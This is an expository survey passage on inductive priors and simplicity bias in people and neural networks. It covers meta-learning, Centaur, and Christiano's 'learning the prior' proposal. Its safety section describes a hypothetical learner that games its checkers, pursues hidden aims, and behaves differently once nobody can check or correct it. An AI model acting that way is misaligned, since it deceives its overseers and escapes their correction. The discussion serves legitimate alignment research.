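All of this assumes a person has a single, stable prior. But Little and Shiffrin's students differed in the curves they expected, and Howe and colleagues note that the weights people give to prior and evidence vary by person and situation.

People can also acquire a prior within a single session. In *Learning Priors for Bayesian Computations in the Nervous System*, participants learned where a target coin tended to be, broadly as an ideal Bayesian would by estimating the average position and the spread from experience.

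Even the way people use a prior changes with experience. In *A theory of learning to infer*, Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2020) try to explain why people neglect prior probabilities in some experiments and evidence in others. They propose that the brain has a limited system for producing approximate answers to questions, and tunes it to the questions it usually meets. The system learns to give less weight to a kind of information that has rarely made a difference.

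To test this, they had 201 people play a game in which a wheel of fortune selected one of two urns and someone drew a ball from it. Participants saw the wheel, the contents of both urns and the ball, and judged which urn it came from. For the first 80 trials, one group had wheels that strongly favoured one urn and urns with nearly equal mixtures of colours, so the prior was informative and the ball was not. The other group had nearly even wheels and very different urns. Both groups then faced the same test trials. A weight of 1 would match Bayes' rule:

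| Training | Weight on the prior | Weight on the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Informative wheel | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Informative urns | 0.78 | 0.92 |

By these weights, the group trained on informative wheels treated a ball that favoured one urn by 9 to 1 as if it favoured that urn by about 4.7 to 1, and the other group treated it as about 7.5 to 1. A small neural network trained on the same trials showed the same pattern much more strongly.

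Dasgupta's thesis reports that the network's limited size produces the bias. With two units in its middle layer, the network under-reacted to evidence in simulations of 15 earlier experiments, much as people had. With eight units, it followed Bayes' rule almost exactly.

The theory may also explain why a famous puzzle gives mixed results. In a city where 85% of taxis are blue and 15% are green, a witness who is right 80% of the time says that the taxi in an accident was green. The chance that it was green is 41%, but people who ignore the proportions of taxis say 80%. In one study, people gave the proportions more weight when each person saw the problem with two different sets of them. According to the theory of Dasgupta and colleagues, a limited system learns to ignore information that never varies, because it has no opportunity to learn that the information is useful.

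These experiments concern stated probabilities, and a person's own preference for simple rules may be more stable. The experiments still raise a problem for measuring that preference. Using a wheel of fortune to find out how a person weighs information may change how they weigh it, and 80 trials seem to be enough to cause that change.

Answers also depend on earlier questions. In another experiment in the thesis, 80 people judged how likely a scene containing one object, such as a table, was to also contain something beginning with a given letter, such as C. Naming a chair, a computer and a curtain as examples raised their estimates by about 14 percentage points, while naming a cannon, a cow and a canoe lowered them by about 15. When the next question asked about C or R without any examples, the estimates were still about 5 points higher or lower.

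Even so, people could still have fixed beliefs about the scene. Dasgupta's explanation is that people think of only some of the possibilities, base an estimate on those and reuse it later. Fixed beliefs could then give varying answers, depending on which possibilities come to mind. But nobody could then recover those beliefs without an account of how people search for possibilities, so an explicit statement of the prior may have to wait for progress at the algorithmic level.

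It is also unclear whether people always prefer the simpler hypothesis. *Human learning of probability distributions is biased toward moderate structural complexity* reports eight experiments in which people saw samples from a distribution and then described it. They reported too many clusters when there was only one, and too few when there were many. A prior that always favoured fewer clusters would not by itself explain the first error. In the model that best fitted people's reports, new structure becomes harder to add as complexity rises, which keeps the result within the limits of memory. Whether this counts as a prior or a memory limit depends on how one divides the mind into parts.

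An engineer can avoid some of these difficulties by trying to identify only the prior of a particular group of people, on a particular family of tasks, after a stated amount of practice. A more ambitious target would be the rule by which people's priors change with experience, since that rule may be more stable than the priors it produces. Testing a proposed rule would require giving the same new task to people with different recent experience.

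### A system whose every weight is readable

A learner's bias can remain unclear even when researchers can inspect the whole system. They can read every weight in a deep neural network, meaning the strength of each connection, and retrain the network as often as they like, but they still disagree about what its bias is and why it works.

*Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023; Sterkenburg discusses the 2025 version) measured the prior of a small network directly. The network took seven yes-or-no inputs, which have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, functions that assign a yes or no to each combination. The researchers set the weights at random 100 million times and recorded which function the network computed each time. A function's share of these samples is its prior probability before training.

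Simple functions came up far more often than complex ones, with complexity measured by a common compression method. A function's probability fell roughly as 2⁻ᴷ, where *K* is its complexity in bits. The number of functions grows as 2ᴷ, with about 2⁸⁰ times as many at 100 bits of complexity as at 20, so a learner with a weaker preference for simplicity would nearly always choose a complex one.

The researchers could also change the networks' prior, which nobody can do to a person. In one type of network, drawing the random weights from a wider range weakens the preference for simplicity. They trained some networks with a strong preference and others with a weak one on 64 of the 128 combinations, then tested them on the other 64. About 2⁶⁴ functions fit the training examples perfectly, so only the prior could favour one over another. When the true function was simple, the networks with the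 weaker preference did much worse than those with the stronger one. Even the weaker preference made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average one. When the true function was very complex, both kinds of network did badly. A learner that chose at random among the fitting functions did no better than chance.

This is impressive by the standard of the four achievements, because Mingard and colleagues could sample the prior, summarise it in a formula, change it, and predict the main effects of the change on what trained networks learned. The dispute is over whether the prior explains why networks succeed on real problems.

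Sterkenburg and colleagues think the classical theorems about small classes of functions leave a gap, because they cannot explain the success of large networks. Zhang and colleagues showed this in 2017 by training networks on a standard image collection whose labels had been replaced with random ones. The networks learned the random labels almost perfectly, so the class of functions they can learn is not small. Yet the same networks did well on new images when they were trained on the real labels.

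Researchers then turned to the idea that networks prefer simple functions among the many that fit. But the classical theorems do not cover the simplicity of a single function, and Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the word "simplicity" makes an assumption about the world look like an established principle. Counting adjustable numbers is also an unreliable measure of simplicity. The family of curves sin(α*x*) has only one adjustable number, α, yet it can divide arbitrarily large sets of suitably chosen points into two groups in every possible way.

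For Sterkenburg, who denies that any simplicity prior is special, the fact that a network's prior resembles 2⁻ᴷ does not explain its success either.

The two sides are closer than they may appear. Mingard and colleagues attribute success to the preference for simplicity combined with structured data, and their results show that the preference helps little when the true function is complex. But they chose the true functions in their main experiments, so someone has to show separately that the correct labels for photographs are simple in a sense that suits the network. Goldblum and colleagues' success in compressing image labels is evidence of this for those images, but it doesn't justify preferring simplicity in general.

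In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for cases where the preference for simple functions does harm. They changed the activation function, the rule each unit of a network uses to turn its total input into an output. The usual rule, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Earlier work had found that ReLU contributes strongly to the preference for simple functions. Teney and colleagues used a training procedure to design a new rule for each of more than 20 data sets, judging each rule by how well networks that used it did on examples they weren't trained on.

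On image classification, the procedure gained very little, and when it started from ReLU it ended with a similar function that engineers already use. On other tasks the new rules helped, and the networks learned more complex functions. One of these tasks used the same images, but the network had to give the digit as a number on a scale instead of choosing among ten labels. Others used 16 tabular data sets, a kind of data on which ordinary networks often do worse than decision trees. In a table, a small change, such as from Friday to Saturday, can change the answer abruptly, and a network biased toward smooth functions is slow to learn this. With the new rules, the networks did as well as the trees.

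Teney and colleagues also found that networks with different activation functions could reach different accuracies at the same measured complexity, so a single complexity score does not fully describe a network's bias. The same may well be true of people, in which case even an accurate measure of how strongly they prefer simplicity would not fully describe their prior.

A fixed bias can also look like a changing one when the amount of training data varies. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats a network as if it chose the explanation that takes the fewest bits in total, counting the bits needed to state it and the extra bits needed to correct its predictions. Suppose a network can recognise water birds by the water in the background, which takes 100 bits to state and 0.2 bits per picture to correct, or by the birds' bodies, which takes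 500 bits to state and needs no correction. Using the background takes fewer bits in total up to 2,000 pictures, after which using the bodies takes fewer. Marty and colleagues found such switches in networks trained on coloured digits, at about the points their theory predicted. Someone who saw only which feature the network used might infer one prior after 1,000 pictures and another after 3,000.

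Knowing which hypotheses the human prior favours would not explain why favouring them works or where it stops working. An engineer with a usable copy of that prior could investigate this much as Teney and colleagues did, by strengthening or weakening the copy's preference for simple hypotheses and recording which tasks become easier or harder.

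## Training a neural network to carry a chosen prior

An explicit prior over rules is easy to read but slow to use, because the learner has to search through an enormous number of rules. A trained neural network answers almost at once, but its built-in bias is a by-product of its design. Several research groups have tried to get both advantages by training a network to generalise as if it had a prior they chose. They mainly use meta-learning, which trains a system on many tasks so that it learns new tasks of the same kind from less data.

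### From a written prior to starting weights

In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2025) worked with formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow an abstract rule. For example, the rule "one or more copies of AB" allows AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. If A stands for a preposition and B for a noun phrase, the same rule covers "under the vase on the table in the library".

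They first wrote down a prior, following an earlier model by Yuan Yang and Steven Piantadosi. That model builds programs from simple operations, gives shorter programs more probability, and searches for one that explains the strings it is given. Given a, aa and aaa, it infers that any number of a's is allowed. In *Reply to Kodner et al.*, Piantadosi and Yang (2022) say the model can learn some key structures of natural language, including recursive hierarchies, in which phrases contain other phrases.

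McCoy and Griffiths chose their own operations, which join pieces of a string, choose between pieces, repeat a piece, nest a piece inside itself (AB, AABB, AAABBB), or make two distant parts of the string correspond. Languages that need few operations get high probability, so this is a simplicity prior relative to a reference machine that they designed.

Yang and Piantadosi's operations could not be reused because a network learns this kind of prior only from samples. In 10,000 languages sampled from their prior, 94.4% contained just one string. Such samples would teach a network very little, though they do no harm when a program uses the prior to choose between hypotheses that fit the data.

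The second step was to sample 25,000 languages from the new prior. Very improbable languages will usually be missing from the sample, so how the network treats them depends on how it generalises from more probable ones.

The last step was a form of meta-learning called MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning). For each language, the computer copies the network and trains the copy to predict the next symbol in strings from that language. It tests the copy on other strings from the same language, then adjusts the weights of the original so that a new copy would do better after the same training. In its basic form, the adjustment is

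$$M_{i+1} = M_i - \gamma\,\nabla_{M_i}\,\mathcal{L}_{L_i}(M'_i),$$

where *Mᵢ* is the set of starting weights after *i* languages, *M′ᵢ* is the copy after training on language *Lᵢ*, and 𝓛 is the copy's loss on the test strings. The gradient ∇ shows how that loss would change if the starting weights changed, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. After 25,000 rounds, the weights should be a good place to start learning any language of this kind.

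The network was an LSTM, which reads a sequence one symbol at a time. Transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, acquired the bias less well. Ordinary training on all 25,000 languages at once also worked much worse than meta-learning. In an earlier version of the paper, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) say that such training gives a network a head start on one task, whereas meta-learning prepares it to learn new ones.

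### Results on formal languages and English

McCoy and Griffiths tested the meta-trained network on the 56 formal languages that Yang and Piantadosi had used, none of which had appeared in the meta-learning. The network needed about as few examples as the Bayesian model. An ordinary network with the same design but random starting weights needed about ten times as many. The Bayesian model took between one minute and seven days to learn a language, while the meta-trained network took at most five minutes and sometimes only ten milliseconds.

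To check that the network had acquired the intended bias, the researchers repeated the procedure with one operation missing from the prior. Without the operation for repetition and nesting, networks did much worse on eight languages that need it. Eight other languages also need an operation that coordinates distant parts, and on these, removing either operation hurt performance similarly.

They then trained the network on 8.6 million words of parents' speech to their children, a task too large for the Bayesian model. The meta-trained network reached a perplexity of 19.66, compared with 19.75 for the ordinary one, an improvement of less than 0.01 bits per word. A perplexity of 20 means that the network is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words.

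A prior should matter more when data are scarce. In the 2023 version, small networks trained on one thirty-second of the text reached a perplexity of 51.2 with the meta-learned start and 57.4 without it, an improvement of about 0.17 bits per word. But large networks gained most when they had a lot of text. McCoy and Griffiths suggest that a large network needs more English to adapt a bias learned from languages with at most ten symbols.

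The meta-trained network was also better at most tests of deep nesting in English, such as accepting "The book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue". It also showed more priming, which is a rise in the probability a network gives a sentence just after seeing the same sentence. McCoy and Griffiths had expected this because their prior included an operation for synchronizing parts of a string, but networks trained without that operation showed just as much priming. McCoy and Griffiths conclude that the method reliably transfers the chosen bias within the family of tasks used for training, and that its effects elsewhere are harder to predict.

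The comment *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?* denies that the simulations show rapid learning of English.

McCoy and Griffiths wrote this prior themselves rather than measuring it in people. Their results are therefore evidence about the method of transfer, which could in principle work with any prior that a computer can sample from. McCoy and Griffiths suggest taking priors from Bayesian models of human thinking. An engineer could sample rules from the grammar that Piantadosi and colleagues fitted to people's judgments about "wudsy" objects, though the network would also learn any errors in that grammar.

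### Whether a starting point is a prior

*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, August 2026) objects that the method does not transfer a prior at all. A prior is a distribution over hypotheses, and it keeps affecting a Bayesian learner's conclusions however long the learner thinks about the same data. MAML produces a single set of starting weights. When the network later learns a language, it only minimises its prediction error, and nothing in that objective favours simple languages.

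A model with a single weight *w* shows how training can lose information about a prior. Suppose each task is to match a target *a*, the loss is (*w* − *a*)², and one training step moves the weight halfway to the target. The loss after that step is (*w* − *a*)²/4, so the best starting weight is the average target. If 90% of tasks have a target of 1 and 10% have a target of 5, the best starting weight is 1.4. It is also 1.4 if half the tasks have a target of 0.4 and half 2.4, so these two priors can't be distinguished from the starting weight alone. A real network has many weights and can store much more, but it may not store the intended prior.

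Stopping training early can make a model's starting point act like a prior. If a weight starts at 1.4 and the target is 5, one step takes it to 3.2. A Bayesian with a normal prior centred on 1.4, who trusted the prior and the observation equally, would also estimate 3.2. But after five steps the weight is 4.89, and with enough steps the starting point has no influence.

Well and colleagues found that the meta-trained network's performance depends on stopping training early. McCoy and Griffiths had trained it on 10 examples of a language for six passes through the data, and on 100 examples for 15. When Well and colleagues continued to 55 passes, the network overfitted, so it kept improving on the training strings while getting worse on new ones. The effect was clearest in languages where few of the test strings had appeared in training.

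Erin Grant and colleagues proved in 2018 that MAML can be read as estimating a prior, and the review *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence* (2020) describes the starting weights as "the learned prior". Well and colleagues reply that the proof covers linear regression with a normal prior over the weights, which is far from this case. They add that MAML does not determine when to stop, so part of the bias comes from the researchers' choice of six or 15 passes.

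Well and colleagues also object that the score on which the network matched the Bayesian model covers only the 25 most frequent strings of each language. They tested the network on the language of *n* As followed by *n* Bs, where a learner has to count the As to know when the string should end. After 1,000 examples, the longest of which had *n* = 16, the network had a perfect score. But it predicted the end of the string correctly only up to *n* = 38, and for longer strings it predicted the end too early. With 100,000 examples, it was correct up to *n* = 45. Yang and Piantadosi's model learned the rule itself, which works for every *n*.

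A network that counts to 38 after seeing nothing longer than 16 has still generalised. Strings with *n* above 38 make up only about one in five million in this language, so failing on them would hardly affect average predictions. But the failure matters to an engineer who wants the network to learn a simple rule and apply it in unfamiliar cases.

McCoy and Griffiths commented on a draft of the objections but do not seem to have published a reply. Their tests with missing operations are still good evidence that the choice of training languages affects what the network learns easily, whether or not one calls that effect a prior.

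### Counters instead of a preference for simplicity

The simplicity of the training languages may matter less than the skills they require. Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, generated 5,000 formal languages with description lengths spread evenly from 0 to 100. They meta-trained some LSTMs mostly on the simpler languages and others mostly on the more complex ones. Both groups learned new languages about equally well, and much better than networks without meta-learning. If meta-learning had transferred the distribution of the training languages, the second group should have preferred complicated explanations and generalised badly. Goodale and colleagues concede that the second group's training favoured medium rather than high complexity, because description lengths have no upper limit.

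Meta-training a network on a single language, with the symbols changed from round to round, could also help it learn other languages. A language that required counting or similar abilities, such as *n* As, *n* Bs and then *n* Cs, could help as much as all 5,000 languages did. Languages that a machine with a small fixed memory can recognise helped little. By contrast, a Bayesian learner that gave all its prior probability to one language could never learn another.

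Goodale and colleagues propose that meta-learning builds reusable mechanisms, such as a counter, that later training can find quickly. To test this, they repeated the procedure with GRUs, which are similar to LSTMs but which other researchers had found unable to learn to count. Meta-learning did not help the GRUs. This result supports the proposal, but they did not look inside the LSTMs for counters.

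McCoy and Griffiths's tests with missing operations fit this account as well as their own. Removing nesting from the prior also removes the languages that would lead a network to develop a counter. In language-of-thought terms, meta-learning may then transfer some of the building blocks but not the probabilities of combining them. An engineer who wanted the network to copy how strongly people prefer one rule to another would need to transfer both.

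### Samples from people were not enough

Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022), in *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases in machines*, started from people's expectations about boards of 16 tiles, each red or white. They collected boards through Gibbs sampling with people. Each participant saw a board with one tile covered and chose its colour so that a "very simple rule" could have generated the board, and the next participant saw the result with a different tile covered. Kumar and colleagues kept the 500 most frequent of the 65,536 possible boards. Because the instructions asked for a simple rule, the samples may exaggerate how strongly people expect simple boards when nobody mentions simplicity.

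For comparison, they trained a network to predict any tile on these boards from the other 15, which it did with over 99% accuracy. They then used the network in place of the participants to generate new boards. These control boards had similar statistics, such as the number of red tiles, but no person had chosen any of their colours.

Kumar and colleagues turned the boards into a game in which the player uncovers tiles one at a time to find all the red ones while revealing as few white ones as possible. People did better on the boards sampled from people than on the control boards. An artificial agent trained for a million games on the boards sampled from people did better on the control boards, which it had never seen. The agent had learned to play the game from samples of the human prior without acquiring the human bias.

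They then gave the agent a second task during training, predicting a description of the hidden board. Some agents predicted descriptions that people had written, such as "like an uneven U shape", while others predicted a computer-written list of the red tiles' coordinates. Another two groups predicted programs for drawing the board. One group's programs used only basic commands such as "move" and "left", while the other's could also use a library of routines that a program-writing system had built from commands it often needed together. The agents worked with numerical summaries of these texts and programs.

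| What the agent also predicted | Boards on which it did better |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Control boards |
| The board itself | No significant difference |
| Lists of coordinates | Control boards |
| People's descriptions | People's boards |
| Programs with basic commands only | No significant difference |
| Programs with library routines | People's boards |

The agent that predicted people's descriptions did better on people's boards than any other agent, but worse on the control boards than the agent with no second task. It had therefore acquired more human strengths and weaknesses, not just more skill.

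Kumar and colleagues attribute this to abstract concepts that shorten descriptions. The phrase "U shape" and a library routine can both capture a figure that a list of coordinates does not. Boards that people described briefly tended to have short programs, but only when the programs could use the library, and the correlation was weak (0.18). On this account, a sample shows which boards people expect but not the concepts that make those boards simple for them.

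The test of human likeness was narrow, since it compared scores on two sets of boards in one game. It does not show that the agents uncovered tiles in the same order as people or would have a human bias in another game. Kumar and colleagues warn that collecting enough descriptions could become too expensive in larger environments, and that a new domain needs its own basic commands.

### Correcting a written prior with people's judgments

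In *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026) combined a written prior with human data by training a network to imitate a Bayesian model and then continuing its training on people's answers. The network receives the examples and the question together, and its weights stay fixed on a new task. Its answers therefore do not depend on the length of training on that task, which avoids the difficulty with stopping early.

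The earlier example with a simple and a complex rule shows how such a network can take on a prior without computing Bayes' rule. The simple rule has a prior of 0.8 and produces a 1 with probability 0.3, while the complex rule produces a 1 with probability 0.7. In 1,000 simulated tasks, about 800 use the simple rule, and 240 of those begin with a 1. Of the 200 that use the complex rule, 140 begin with a 1. The next datum is also a 1 in 72 of the 240 simple-rule tasks and 98 of the 140 complex-rule tasks, or 170 out of 380. A network that learns this frequency will give the next datum a 44.7% chance of being a 1, the same result as Bayes' rule. The prior is set only by how often each rule appears in the simulated tasks.

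In the Number Game, people judge which numbers belong to a hidden set. After this first stage, the network's answers correlated at 0.997 with the Bayesian model's. Lake and colleagues then trained it on people's answers for 178 sets of numbers and tested it on 51 others. They did much the same for the wudsy task and the categories that Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins studied. The table gives the log probability of the held-out human answers; closer to zero is better.

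| Model | Number Game | Wudsy task | Shepard's categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian model | −31,333 | −79,023 | −5,554 |
| Network trained only on the Bayesian model | −31,436 | −77,250 | −5,601 |
| Network trained only on people's answers | −31,465 | −106,926 | −5,925 |
| Network trained on both | −28,158 | −69,424 | −5,261 |

Training on people's answers alone gave the worst results in all three tasks, and training on both those answers and the written prior gave the best, so the written prior helped a great deal with this little human data.

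On the wudsy task, the rules that best described the network had 2.2 fewer operations on average after the second stage than before it. When the correct rule was "the largest blue object", for example, both people and the network leaned toward the simpler rule "blue". Lake and colleagues' written prior already favoured short rules, but apparently not strongly enough to match people.

That shift need not mean that people's prior is simpler, because the second stage can change anything about how the network answers. In the Number Game, Lake and colleagues kept the Bayesian model and adjusted only its prior, with a separate probability for each of its 5,084 hypotheses. The predictions did not improve (the score was −31,419). When they also adjusted the likelihoods, the score rose to −28,737, close to the network's. Most of the original model's error therefore seems to lie in how it connects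 hypotheses to data. For instance, after seeing 66 and 78, the trained network gave some weight to "numbers ending in 6", which the Bayesian model rules out because 78 does not end in 6.

The network can also represent differences between groups of people. For Shepard's categories, Lake and colleagues gave it each participant's age group, either 18 to 21 or 60 to 87. After the first 16 trials, single-feature rules made up 17% of its best-fitting rules for the younger group and 5% for the older one, compared with 2% before training on human data. An engineer could choose which group the network imitates, but the older group's answers may also reflect the task's demands on memory, since earlier trials did not stay on the screen.

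### Whether human text and choices already transfer the prior

Large language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so they might already have absorbed much of the human prior. The most ambitious attempt to build on this is Centaur, which the psychologist Marcel Binz and colleagues introduced in 2025. According to Helmholtz Munich's *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*, Centaur's training data contain more than ten million decisions by over 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments. Binz and colleagues described each experiment in words and used the results to train Llama 3.1, an existing language model, to predict what each participant would choose next.

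Centaur predicts people's choices better than existing psychological models do in 159 of the 160 experiments. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) adds that Centaur also outperforms them on some tasks that were not in its training data. These results are some of the best evidence that a network can learn regularities of human choice that apply to more than one task.

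Critics dispute that Centaur works as people do. The magazine Science (2025) reported that it could recall too many digits and respond faster than any human. Namazova and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, call it a significant step in predicting behaviour but not yet a reliable substitute for human participants. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, see a fundamental limitation in how it understands instructions, and *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* suggests in its title that the model may bypass the tasks. Shortcuts can work well on data from these tasks. If someone has pressed the left button nine times out of ten, a model can predict another left press without knowing what the buttons do. Live Science asked Centaur's developers about the newer criticism but had received no answer when it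 published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*

Even an accurate match in behaviour does not show what causes that behaviour. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) discusses a task in which people make two choices in a row to win a reward. Some plan ahead, others mostly repeat whatever won last time, and many mix the two. When Centaur does the task itself, it reproduces this spread of strategies, but it has no explicit mechanism for planning the first choice. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a model of behaviour without cognition and argues that the same method would fit almost any data with statistical regularities. *Centaur: A model without a theory* accepts that the data set is valuable but disputes Centaur's contribution to a unified theory of the mind.

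An engineer may not need a theory, but would still have trouble extracting a prior from Centaur, because it was trained on people's choices, and people with different priors can make the same choices, as Anna and Ben did. Centaur could therefore be more useful to a machine that needs to predict what people will do than to one that needs a prior for its own updating.

Researchers can measure a language model's prior with the methods they use on people. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, ran iterated learning with GPT-4, using each answer to produce the data for the next question. They ran 100 of these chains in each experiment, on subjects including the strength of causes, proportions and everyday quantities. The model learned only from the data in each question, and its weights never changed. The resulting priors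 broadly resembled those that earlier iterated learning experiments had found in people.

That resemblance could come from shared knowledge of the world rather than a shared bias. A person or language model that has read enough about films will have a good idea of how long they last. Unfamiliar rules would be a stronger test, because neither people nor models could rely on remembered facts. For this reason, the match between language models' and people's answers on the wudsy task is better evidence of a shared bias.

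For the chains to reveal a prior, the model must also sample its answers from a posterior. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) examines whether models do this or choose deterministically. A deterministic model would distort the prior, as would people who always choose the likelier rule, and running more chains would not correct the distortion.

Asking the model to state its prior avoids the chain, but the model might not use the prior it states. *AutoElicit* (2024) describes a way to check. The researchers ask a language model for a prior over the settings of a simple formula, then separately have it make predictions from examples. They work out which settings would produce those predictions and compare them with the stated prior. The check works only if the predictions roughly follow the formula, so it is easier to apply to a few numerical measurements than to open-ended hypotheses,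 where an engineer would most want human guidance.

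## Using human judgments as the prior for a machine's search

An engineer who can keep asking people questions while a machine learns does not need a copy of people's prior. In *Learning the prior*, Christiano (2020) proposed having the machine search for hypotheses and people judge them.

Suppose someone wants to forecast the next few years and has a record of past questions with their answers. If the record is short, a person can read it, learn from it and make the forecasts. If there are too many new questions, people can answer a random sample of them, and a neural network can learn to answer the rest in the same way. But nobody can read a record with billions of entries. A network could train on it directly, but it would generalise according to its own inductive bias and might reach conclusions that no person who had read the record would accept.

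Christiano's answer is to search for a text *Z* that people can read in place of the record. It might contain a few forecasting methods, some background assumptions and estimates of important quantities. The machine looks for the *Z* that maximises

$$\log \text{Prior}(Z) + \sum_{(x,\,y)\,\in\,D} \log P(y \mid x, Z),$$

where *D* is the record and each *x* is a question with answer *y*. People supply both parts of the score. Prior(*Z*) is how plausible they find *Z* before seeing the record, and *P(y | x, Z)* is the probability they would give to an answer if they took *Z* as true. This is Bayes' rule in logarithms without the denominator, so the winning *Z* is the one that a person who could read the whole record would consider most probable. Nobody has to think about more than one entry at a time.

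People cannot judge every candidate text and every entry, so networks learn to imitate both kinds of judgment. When the search ends, people use the winning *Z* to answer a random sample of the new questions, and a network learns from those answers to answer the rest.

The networks are rewarded only for matching people's judgments. If they were rewarded for being right about the record, they could store facts about it in their own weights, where nobody would check whether those facts were plausible. Christiano compares the person to the programming language of a universal prior and *Z* to the chosen program, which makes the human mind the reference machine.

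### Huskies on snow

Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with Christiano, named it imitative generalisation. In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, Barnes explains it with photographs of dogs. Every husky in the labelled photographs stands on snow, but some huskies in the new photographs stand on grass. The people who help with the labelling know what dogs are but cannot tell the breeds apart.

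Suppose the search compares two instructions for recognising a husky, with these illustrative scores in bits:

| Instruction (*Z*) | Plausibility | Fit to the labelled photographs | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lower half of the picture is mostly white | −40 | −5 | −45 |
| The dog is large and looks like a wolf | −10 | −15 | −25 |

The rule about white pixels fits better by 10 bits, perhaps because people apply it more consistently than they judge whether a dog looks like a wolf. A search that considered only fit would therefore choose it. Adding the human prior to the fit favours the description of the dog by 20 bits, or about a million to one. People who use that description will recognise a husky on grass, and so will a network that imitates them.

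The example works only if the two instructions fit about equally well. If the fit scores come from 100 photographs, the rule about white pixels gains 0.1 bits per photograph, so 300 photographs would cancel its 30-bit disadvantage in plausibility. With 1,000 similar photographs, its combined score would be 70 bits higher than the other instruction's. A third instruction could prevent this by describing the dog and adding that huskies in this collection stand on snow. It would fit well and still be plausible, but the search would have to find it.

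Choosing one *Z* also differs from full Bayesian reasoning, which averages over every possible *Z*. Suppose the most probable *Z* has a posterior of 40% and implies "yes", while two others have 30% each and imply "no". Choosing the most probable *Z* gives "yes", although "no" has a probability of 60%. Christiano wanted *Z* to express uncertainty, for example by giving a range of 2 to 3 for the number of people each patient infects. The plausibility score then measures how far *Z* departs from what people believed before. For someone who initially thought every value from 0 to 8 equally likely, narrowing the range to 2 to 3 takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. But Becker-Kahn (2022), in *Notes on Learning the Prior*, finds it hard to see how the procedure as written could produce anything but the most probable *Z*.

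### Why the prior might matter for safety

Christiano's main motive was safety, for reasons he set out in a companion essay, *Better priors as a safety problem*. Universal priors tend to agree in the long run, but a learner with a poor one can improve its predictions sooner by finding and switching to a better one.

Christiano imagines a universal prior based on an inefficient language in which programs have to repeat every character ten times. A rule that takes 1,000 characters in a better language takes 10,000 in this one. But suppose an interpreter for the better language takes 200 characters, or 2,000 with the repetition. A program can then start with the interpreter and state the rule in its original 1,000 characters, for a total of 3,000. This program is far shorter, so the learner will probably find the rule that way.

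He thinks the same could happen with more sensible languages and with neural networks. An intelligent agent that knew nothing about its world could still work out a better prior than one based on random programs, for instance by ignoring worlds where nobody exists to make predictions. If such an agent has a short description, a learner may come to predict by running the agent.

The agent's aims may then differ from those of the people who trained the learner. It might aim for answers that look right to whoever checks them, which could be easier to learn than being accurate about things nobody can check. Or it might have an unrelated aim, predict well only while that serves the aim, and behave very differently once nobody can check or correct it. Christiano proposes giving the original learner a prior so good that no learner inside it could predictably do better.

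This argument is theoretical, and Christiano was unsure how serious the problem would be in practice. The most doubtful step is the claim that the inner learner would have aims. In the example with the inefficient language, the better prior is just an interpreter, which has no aims.

Rohin Shah doubts that a solution requires human-like priors. Researchers already need methods for dealing with networks that have unwanted aims, and those methods might also fix dangerous priors. Shah would welcome that, because Christiano's procedure may be much harder to use than ordinary training. The procedure does not remove the need for those methods. Becker-Kahn and Shah both note that a network trained to imitate people could still have a different aim, and answer as they would only while that served its aim.

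Barnes gives a reason that depends less on hidden aims. People can only train a machine on questions whose answers they can judge, so the machine may learn to give the answers a person would give, even where it has learned something better from its data. People who had a good *Z* would know more of what the machine knows, so a machine that imitated them would leave less of its knowledge unused.

### Whether the network's own bias returns

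A reader of Christiano's proposal asked whether it only moves the problem, since the network that imitates people has as strange a bias as any other network. Christiano replied that this network never has to generalise to a new kind of question. People answer a random sample of the new questions, so the network trains on the same kind of question it will later answer. In Barnes's example, people generalise from snow to grass, and the network only has to answer the remaining questions as they would.

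Random sampling limits the average error but can miss rare errors. Another commenter imagined a network that learns from some human answers, then handles ten times as many questions and gives one catastrophic answer among them on average. With 1,000 human answers and 10,000 further questions, the chance of a catastrophic answer is 1 in 10,000 per question. Such a network has about a 90% chance of giving no catastrophic answer on the first 1,000 questions, and about a 63% chance of giving at least one on the next 10,000. Christiano agreed that rare failures need a separate solution. He also expected that slightly altered images could still fool an image classifier trained this way, as they fool ordinary ones.

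Becker-Kahn points out that even the claim that both sets of questions are of the same kind is an idealisation. The network answers its questions later than people answered theirs. If it could tell the date, or whether anyone could still modify it, it might behave differently. Barnes notes that if the network is too weak to imitate people well, its limitations will partly determine how it generalises.

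The reply therefore answers the original question about bias but not the worry about hidden aims. It also depends on people judging *Z* well and then using it to answer the new questions correctly.

### How well people can judge plausibility

In a comment on Barnes's explanation, Richard Ngo objected that people are very bad at giving prior probabilities even to fairly simple statements, which he considers the main reason we need science. Barnes answered that science mostly collects more data and still needs a prior. Barnes also argued that we have no better prior than the best judgment of people with AI assistance. Those people can adopt a neural network's prior on any subject where they think it is better than their own.

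That last point assumes people know when their judgment is worse. Someone who finds Thor a more natural explanation of lightning than Maxwell's equations has no reason to defer to a network that ranks the equations higher. Fit to the record would correct this mistake only if the record contained enough about lightning.

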